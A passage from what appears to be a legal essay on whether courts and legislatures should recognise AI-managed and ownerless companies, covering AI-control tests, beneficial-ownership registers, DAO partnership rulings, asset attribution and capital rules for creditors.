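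The company still existed, but it lost the lawsuit because its secretary in London could not sue without authority from the directors, who were enemies and could not give it. A forum could similarly accept that the ownerless company exists but deny that anyone has authority to act for it.

Courts apply a control test only where a rule requires one. In 1953 an English court held that a film company formed in Britain was not British under a law that reserved benefits for British films. Americans owned 90 percent of the company, and it had hardly any assets or staff. But in *Barcelona Traction* (1970), the International Court of Justice would not let Belgium bring a claim on behalf of a Canadian company with Belgian owners, because the company's nationality depended on where it was formed. A court is therefore unlikely to apply a control test for AI unless a statute requires it.

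The 2024 law on TikTok shows how a modern legislature might write such a statute. It required the video app's Chinese-founded parent, ByteDance, to sell the American business or lose access to the American market. ByteDance's holding company is in the Cayman Islands, and institutional investors own about 60 percent of it. Its Chinese co-founder, Zhang Yiming, owns about 20 percent but holds most of the votes. A company meets the law's definition of control if people or entities from a designated country own at least 20 percent of it, or if it is "subject to the direction or control" of such people.

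The law also bars the American business, after a sale, from having any operational relationship with its former affiliates, including cooperation over the algorithm that recommends videos. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. A year later, a new joint venture took over TikTok's American operations. ByteDance kept 19.9 percent of the venture and licensed the algorithm to it. When Milhaupt and colleagues wrote in May 2026, a lawsuit over whether this arrangement satisfied the law was pending.

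The fixed percentage is easy to apply, but it encourages companies to stay just below it. The rule on algorithms addresses a forum's concern about AI more directly, because it covers what the business relies on to make its decisions. Even if humans own every share of a company, they may be unable to run it without one particular AI system.

Control tests can also lead to milder measures than a forced sale. Italy took away the governance rights of Sinochem, the Chinese state-owned company that was the largest shareholder in the tire maker Pirelli, but let it keep its shares. When a Japanese company bought U.S. Steel, the American government took a "golden share" that lets it veto important decisions. A forum could similarly let an AI-run company keep its warehouse on condition that a human can veto a sale. But Pirelli and U.S. Steel were domestic companies of the governments that acted. A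 forum cannot rewrite a Delaware company's charter, so it would have to attach the condition to the land or to a local permit.

### A control test for AI

A statute on AI control could use a test like this:

A company is under AI control if an AI system decides when the company buys or sells land, borrows money or goes to court, and no human has both the legal right and the practical means to stop such a decision before it takes effect.

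The list of decisions is deliberately short, because a test that covered every purchase would include an ordinary investment firm whose program buys shares faster than anyone could object.

If an AI adviser recommends buying a second warehouse and a human director decides whether to do it, the company is not under AI control. This is true even if the director has followed every recommendation so far, since the advice may be good. The answer could change if the system sent her 40 contracts an hour before they were due to close, because she would have the right to refuse them but no practical means of judging them. A court would need evidence of how much time and information she had, so this test is slower to apply than a 20 percent threshold.

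Suppose an AI manager makes a company's decisions, but a human has two days to block any purchase or loan above $50,000. For transactions above that amount, the veto keeps the company outside the test. The manager could still borrow $49,000 twenty times, so the statute would have to add related transactions together.

An AIC without such a veto would probably be under AI control. Its member can replace the AI agent or dissolve the company, but may learn of a purchase only afterward. It is unclear whether the member could add a veto. The Delaware draft does not let an operating agreement vary the section that puts the agent in charge, yet that section also requires the agent to follow the operating agreement. A forum that cared only whether some human could eventually stop the business could drop the words "before it takes effect" and count the power to replace the AI system as enough, which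 would let the AIC pass the test.

The ownerless company would fail either version of the test. So would Bayern's LLC with 1,000 members, who have no practical way to overrule the software. The test works on both companies because it does not depend on how many owners they have.

The Delaware draft would provide some of the evidence, because it requires both the AI manager and the member to document their every action in a signed record. These records could show that a human approved a purchase, but not whether the human understood it.

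### What ownership registers record

Officials trying to find out who controls a company often start with a register of beneficial owners, the human beings who ultimately own or control it. In the United States, the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 originally required most small companies to report anyone who owned at least 25 percent or exercised substantial control. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States. Foreign companies that register to do business in a US state still have to report, but they do not have to name American beneficial owners.

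A Delaware AIC therefore reports nothing to this register. An Argentine automated company that registered in Ohio would have to report, but a filing that named nobody could mean either that Americans own and run the company or that no human does. The Treasury assumed when it designed the system that at least one human exercises substantial control over every company.

Since 2022, a foreign company that wants to own land in Britain has had to register and identify its beneficial owners. These include anyone with more than 25 percent of the shares or votes, and anyone else with significant influence or control. A company with no such owner must give details of its managing officers, such as its directors, managers or secretary. If a foreign company does not register, the land registry will not record it as the owner, but the company still exists and can sue and be sued.

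The ownerless company would have no beneficial owner to report. If it also had no human officers, it probably could not complete the form truthfully, because the form asks for details of people or legal entities and software is neither. But a Cayman Islands foundation company could name its directors and secretary, even if they all left every decision to an AI system. The register would then list the officers correctly but mislead readers about who controlled the company.

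A nominee, someone who holds a position or shares for another, makes these registers even less reliable. Suppose the founder of the ownerless company pays a friend to become its only member, with 100 percent ownership, and to promise never to interfere. The American statute normally excludes nominees from the owners a company must report, but the exclusion covers those acting for "another individual". An AI system is not an individual, so the friend would arguably be the right person to report. The filing could then be true without revealing that an AI system controls the company.

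A forum could make this harder by asking about control directly. Florida already requires every buyer of land to sign an affidavit. A forum worried about AI could require a named human to swear, for each company that buys land, that they have the right and the means to stop the company from selling the land. The paid friend could truthfully claim to own the company, but would risk prosecution by falsely swearing to have that control.

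## What follows if a court refuses recognition

If an Ohio court refuses to recognize a Delaware company, the company still exists in Delaware, and the ruling binds only the parties to that case. But someone in Ohio still has to own the warehouse, draw on the bank account and pay the bills. Courts usually look for the people behind the business. That works reasonably well for the AI-managed company, but not for the ownerless company, which has no such people.

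### From the courtroom to the unpaid bills

The company first loses its power to sue. If it sues its bank to get a deposit back, the court dismisses the claim because there is no claimant, as the Munich court did with the English cosmetics retailer. The money does not become the bank's, but nobody has an obvious right to demand it.

By the same logic, nobody can sue the company. Lazard's English judgment against the Moscow bank was void because the bank no longer existed. A visitor injured in the warehouse would have to sue someone else.

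Ownership of the warehouse also becomes doubtful. At common law, a deed to a buyer that does not exist transfers nothing. On a strict view, the seller would keep both the building and the price, which is the kind of windfall Bayern objected to in his example of the robot-controlled house.

Contracts have a similar problem, because they need two parties. Under American agency law, a person who signs for a principal that does not exist normally becomes a party to the contract. An AI agent cannot become a party, and section 1357.08 of Ohio's House Bill 469 would void any attempt to hold an AI system liable. But a human contractor who signs a lease on the agent's instructions could be personally bound by it.

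If nobody agreed to buy the forklifts, nobody owes the dealer the price. The dealer could ask for them back, or sue whoever now has them for unjust enrichment. The injured visitor's claim doesn't depend on a contract, but the visitor still needs someone to pay it.

### Treating the business as a partnership

Courts often avoid these results by treating the body as a general partnership, in which each partner is liable for all the debts. Forming a partnership requires no filing. Under California's statute, one exists whenever two or more persons carry on a business for profit as co-owners, "whether or not the persons intend to form a partnership".

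The recent American cases on DAOs show how courts look for responsible people behind a body that claims to have none. The courts were not refusing recognition, because these DAOs had no charter to recognize.

One case began in November 2021, when a developer for bZx, a cryptocurrency trading and lending platform, opened a Word document attached to a fraudulent email. The sender obtained the developer's private key and took about $55 million. Three months earlier, the LLC that controlled the platform had handed it to a DAO and dissolved. One founder had said that if regulators demanded compliance, there would be nothing to do "because we've given it all to the community". Nineteen users who had lost $1.7 million between them sued for negligence. They alleged that the DAO's compensation plan would take thousands of years to repay everyone.

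In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California let much of the case proceed. It ruled that the users who sued had plausibly alleged a partnership among all holders of the DAO's tokens, because holders could vote on its business and share its profits. The court did not consider this a radical extension of partnership law, since the people behind the DAO had chosen not to register it as an LLC. It dismissed the claims against two LLCs because the complaint did not show that they had held tokens or helped manage the DAO.

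The DAO's successor, Ooki DAO, lost a case brought by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American derivatives regulator. The CFTC (2023) reported that a federal court had held that the DAO was a "person" under the Commodity Exchange Act and was liable for running an illegal trading platform. The court imposed a $643,542 penalty and ordered the DAO's website shut down. In a separate administrative order, the CFTC found the founders liable, as members, for debts arising from the DAO's violations.

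Nobody had defended the DAO. A lawyer quoted in Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* explained that anyone who appeared for it might be identified as a member and become personally liable. The judgment has limited value as precedent because the court heard only one side.

The most detailed ruling is *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Andrew Samuels lost money on about 132 tokens issued by Lido, which pools customers' cryptocurrency and keeps part of the rewards it earns. A company called Dolphin argued that Lido was autonomous software and could not be sued. Judge Vince Chhabria rejected that argument at the pleading stage because the complaint described "the actions of an entity run by people". Lido had a treasury and more than 70 employees, and its tokenholders voted on decisions.

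Chhabria also held that three investment firms, Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly, were plausibly partners because they had taken part in running Lido or said they would. He dismissed a fourth, Robot Ventures, because the complaint showed little more than its purchase of tokens. Samuels's theory of partnership is narrower than the one in *Sarcuni* because it covers only token holders with a meaningful say in the business.

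Later rulings have been about procedure. In September 2025 the court in *Samuels* found that any right to arbitrate had been waived, according to the law firm Duane Morris (2025). The next month the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit reached a similar result in *Houghton v. Polychain Alchemy, LLC* (2025), a suit by buyers of another DAO's tokens in which an investment firm had litigated for twenty months before asking for arbitration. The appeals court did not decide whether the DAO was a partnership. The earlier rulings in *Sarcuni* and *Samuels* tested whether the complaints were legally sufficient, so neither court had found as a fact that anyone was a partner.

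A chartered company also has a defense that these DAOs lacked. As *Sarcuni* notes, California's partnership law excludes associations formed under other kinds of statute, which would include an LLC act. Before treating a Delaware LLC as a partnership, a court would have to decide that California need not recognize the company formed under Delaware's statute. New York's highest court declined to take a similar step in the steamboat case, but German courts take one under the real-seat rule.

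### The AI-managed company

The AI-managed company has only one member, so it cannot be a partnership, which requires at least two. The closest equivalent is to treat the member as owning the business directly, as the German court did with the English company in 2026. The member would then owe all the company's debts.

The humans who own the member would probably keep their limited liability, as they would in Germany, so refusal would help creditors only if the member has money of its own. If the company is an AIC, refusal might change little, since the Delaware draft already requires the member to keep the company adequately capitalized.

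Creditors also have to sue the member in a court with jurisdiction over it. The court in *Sarcuni* explained that jurisdiction over a partnership does not automatically extend to each partner. It dismissed the claims against one founder, Tom Bean, who had argued that he had too little contact with California. A member that put an AI agent in charge of a Columbus warehouse would find that argument harder to make in Ohio.

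### The ownerless company

The partnership approach fails for the ownerless company because it has no partners. Dolphin's argument that Lido was just software failed because people were plainly running it. The argument would be much stronger for a company in which software makes every decision, but if it succeeded, an injured visitor would have nobody to sue.

The founder is the obvious person to hold liable. A court could do so for debts incurred before the founder withdrew, or for carelessness in setting up the system, but a lease that the software signs six years later is much harder to connect to the founder. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California observed in a footnote that partners may not be liable for what a partnership did before they joined. Partnership law also generally limits former partners' liability for debts incurred after they leave.

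If a court refused to recognize Bayern's LLC with 1,000 powerless members, all 1,000 could be partners under the approach in *Sarcuni*. Under Samuels's theory, the court would look for members with a meaningful say in the business, and might treat only the 20 whom the founder paid to block any change as partners.

### Who would get the assets?

If the ownerless company cannot own its assets in Ohio, a court could give them to the developer or operator of the AI system, to the state, or to a receiver acting for creditors.

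Section 1357.05(B) of House Bill 469 takes the first course by attributing the assets to the person responsible for the system, but it does not cover debts. Section 1357.06 makes owners and users liable for harm and allows claims against a developer if a defect caused it, but it does not cover unpaid suppliers. A developer could therefore receive the warehouse without clearly owing anything to the suppliers who equipped it.

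Property without an owner traditionally goes to the state. In England, the property of a dissolved company passes to the Crown as *bona vacantia*, or ownerless goods. American states have similar powers, known as escheat. Under an old common-law rule, a dissolved corporation's land went back to whoever had granted it, its other property went to the state, and its debts were extinguished. Courts later abandoned this rule and used the assets to pay creditors first.

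Letting the state take everything would be hard to defend, because the company still exists in Delaware and has not abandoned its property. When North Dakota forced the Minnesota hospital to sell its farmland, the hospital at least received the proceeds. Letting the state take the property would also give it a financial reason to refuse recognition.

A receiver is a person appointed by a court to take charge of property, collect debts and pay creditors. Appointing one seems the best of the three courses, because the money goes to people with claims on the business and the court doesn't have to pretend that a developer always owned it. This can work even for a company that no longer exists. In *Russian and English Bank v. Baring Brothers* (1936), the House of Lords let a liquidator, who performs a similar role, sue in the name of a bank that Soviet law had dissolved. If money is left after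 the receiver pays the creditors, the court still has to decide who owns it. Returning it to the company in Delaware would be simplest, but the court would then be accepting that the company exists.

### An example with $5 million

Suppose a company has $5 million in assets and owes suppliers $3 million. A forklift then injures a visitor, who has a valid claim for $4 million. None of the debts is secured, all rank equally, and there are no legal costs.

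If Ohio recognizes the company, $5 million has to cover $7 million in claims, so each creditor receives about 71 cents on the dollar. The suppliers get $2.14 million and the visitor gets $2.86 million. The other outcomes depend on who replaces the company and what else that person owns or owes.

| Treatment | Suppliers receive | Visitor receives | Unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition, with no new capital | $2.14 million | $2.86 million | $2 million |
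| Member liable, with at least $2 million to spare | $3 million | $4 million | Nothing |
| Member liable, with no other assets and a $3 million bank debt of its own | $1.5 million | $2 million | $3.5 million |
| Attribution to an operator who is responsible for the harm | Nothing | $4 million | $3 million |
| Attribution to a developer whose software had no defect | Nothing | Nothing | $7 million |
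| Receiver, before fees | $2.14 million | $2.86 million | $2 million |

For the AI-managed company, the second and third rows apply instead of partnership treatment. If the member is rich, every creditor is paid in full after refusal. If the member has debts of its own, refusal leaves the company's creditors worse off than recognition would. While the company exists separately, its assets go to its own creditors first, but once those assets belong to the member, the member's bank can share in them too, and $5 million has to cover $10 million in claims. For the ownerless company, partnership treatment would add no money, because there is nobody to supply it.

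The attribution rows assume that a court reads section 1357.05(B) literally and transfers the assets without the contract debts. The operator would keep $1 million after paying the visitor, and the developer would keep the full $5 million. The developer's result also depends on the visitor having failed to find any other responsible owner or user. A court would probably avoid these results, either by transferring the debts along with the assets or by letting the suppliers sue for unjust enrichment. If the court limited the recipient's liability to the value of the assets, the creditors would receive the same amounts as under recognition.

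### Does refusal let the company escape?

These figures support a serious objection to refusing recognition, which is that refusal can remove the only defendant with any money. The company could sign a five-year lease, stop paying after a year and argue that it had never existed in Ohio. Its money in Delaware would be safe from an Ohio judgment, and the landlord would have to start again in a Delaware court.

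*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that AI agents act through companies called A-corps. Anything an AI system did under an A-corp's identity would be the A-corp's own act, and the A-corp could not argue that the system had exceeded its authority. This rule would protect outsiders only where a court accepts that the A-corp exists.

One reply is that refusal can be one-sided, so that others can sue the company but it cannot sue them. American registration laws already treat unregistered foreign companies in much the same way. Another route is to treat the company as an unincorporated association. According to *Samuels*, the court in the Ooki case held that the CFTC had adequately alleged that the DAO was one, and California law allows people to sue such associations. An ownerless company may not qualify, since an association normally has members, so a legislature would do better to provide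 expressly that such companies can be sued.

A one-way rule can also hurt creditors. Suppose $1 million of the company's $5 million is rent that tenants still owe. If the company cannot sue for the rent and the tenants keep it, the visitor's share falls from $2.86 million to $2.29 million. The court could avoid this by letting a receiver collect the rent.

Estoppel, which stops people from denying something they led others to rely on, would help in many contract cases. The company signed the lease as a company, so it could not escape the lease by denying that it existed. The bank also could not accept the company's deposits and then claim that it had no customer. In *Cranson v. IBM* (1964), Maryland's highest court applied estoppel to a business whose lawyer had forgotten to file its charter. IBM had sold the business typewriters on credit and treated it as a corporation, so IBM could not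 make one of its officers personally liable for the price.

Estoppel would divide the creditors fairly sensibly. The suppliers could not hold the company's member liable, because they chose to deal with a limited company, but the injured visitor, who made no such choice, could. In the example, the suppliers would receive $2.14 million, and a solvent member would have to pay only the $1.14 million still owed to the visitor. But estoppel binds only the people involved in the dealings, so it would not stop Ohio's attorney general from enforcing a ban.

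The most complete reply is to recognize the company for only some purposes. A court could accept that the company exists when dealing with its lawsuits, contracts and debts, but refuse to let it keep land or take on new business. The law already treats a dissolved company much like this while someone winds up its affairs. The judgment against Ooki DAO is also limited in this way, because being a person under the Commodity Exchange Act does not give the DAO the legal capacity to own a warehouse.

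The drawback of partial recognition is that a landlord would not know in advance which purposes a judge would accept. A statute could remove much of that uncertainty by listing them. Partial recognition would then differ little from full recognition combined with a rule on land, and the latter is easier to explain to a bank or a title insurer.

### Refusal or capital rules?

Some people object to AI companies because of their limited liability. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) warns that giving AI systems a similar shield would let humans hide behind them and worsen existing problems in corporate law. *How to Count AIs* instead favors ordinary limited liability for the humans who own A-corps. A state could remove the shield by refusing recognition, or keep it and require each company to be adequately funded.

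In a paper abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026), Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank explains why ordinary capital rules may fail. AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can split one business among many of them, each with little capital.

The company in the example could split into ten, each with $500,000 in assets and $300,000 in trade debts. Each would satisfy a rule requiring at least $100,000 more in assets than in debts. If one of them injured the visitor, its $500,000 would have to cover $4.3 million in claims. The visitor would receive about $465,000 instead of $2.86 million, while the other nine companies would still have $1.8 million left after paying their suppliers.

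Zucca would add together the liability of entities under common control, which in the example would restore the visitor's $2.86 million. Refusing recognition could have a similar effect if one member owned all ten companies, because their assets and debts would all pass to that member. But adding up liability is the more precise remedy, because refusing recognition would also let the member's own creditors claim against those assets, and suppliers would lose the separate companies they thought they were dealing with.

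Neither refusing recognition nor applying rules on common control works easily for ten companies without owners. If a court refused recognition, there would be no member to hold liable, and "common control" normally means control by a person or another company. A statute could treat companies as connected if the same AI system makes their decisions, but that could also cover unrelated companies that had merely bought the same product.

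Shared software creates a separate danger, because one defect can cause harm at many companies at once. If a faulty update made a popular AI agent switch off the fire alarms in 1,000 warehouses, an insurer that had expected a few fires a year could face hundreds in one night. Zucca argues that the developer's incentives then matter most, although developers currently bear only a small fraction of such losses. A developer would take efficient care only if it had to bear nearly all of the loss that the companies using its model could not pay. If nobody could observe its safety work, the developer would have to bear all the harm its defects caused.

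Refusing to recognize the companies would not address this, because their members did not write the software. House Bill 469 would at least make developers liable for harmful defects, but it does not require them to hold any capital. Zucca also cautions against copying the insurance rule that a firm must hold enough capital to survive 99.5 percent of possible outcomes. A shared failure with a probability of 1 in 1,000 could fall outside that 99.5 percent, so making it rarer might not reduce the capital a developer must hold.

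For most victims, capital rules that count connected companies together seem better than refusal. Such rules require companies to set money aside before an accident, whereas refusal comes afterward and helps only if a solvent person is behind the company. A member that expected Ohio to disregard its company might buy more insurance, but an ownerless company has no member to react. Ohio cannot rewrite Delaware's capital requirements, but it could require liability insurance for every AI-run warehouse in Ohio, whoever owns it. Insurers would then have their own reasons to ask which software runs a warehouse and how many other warehouses depend on it.
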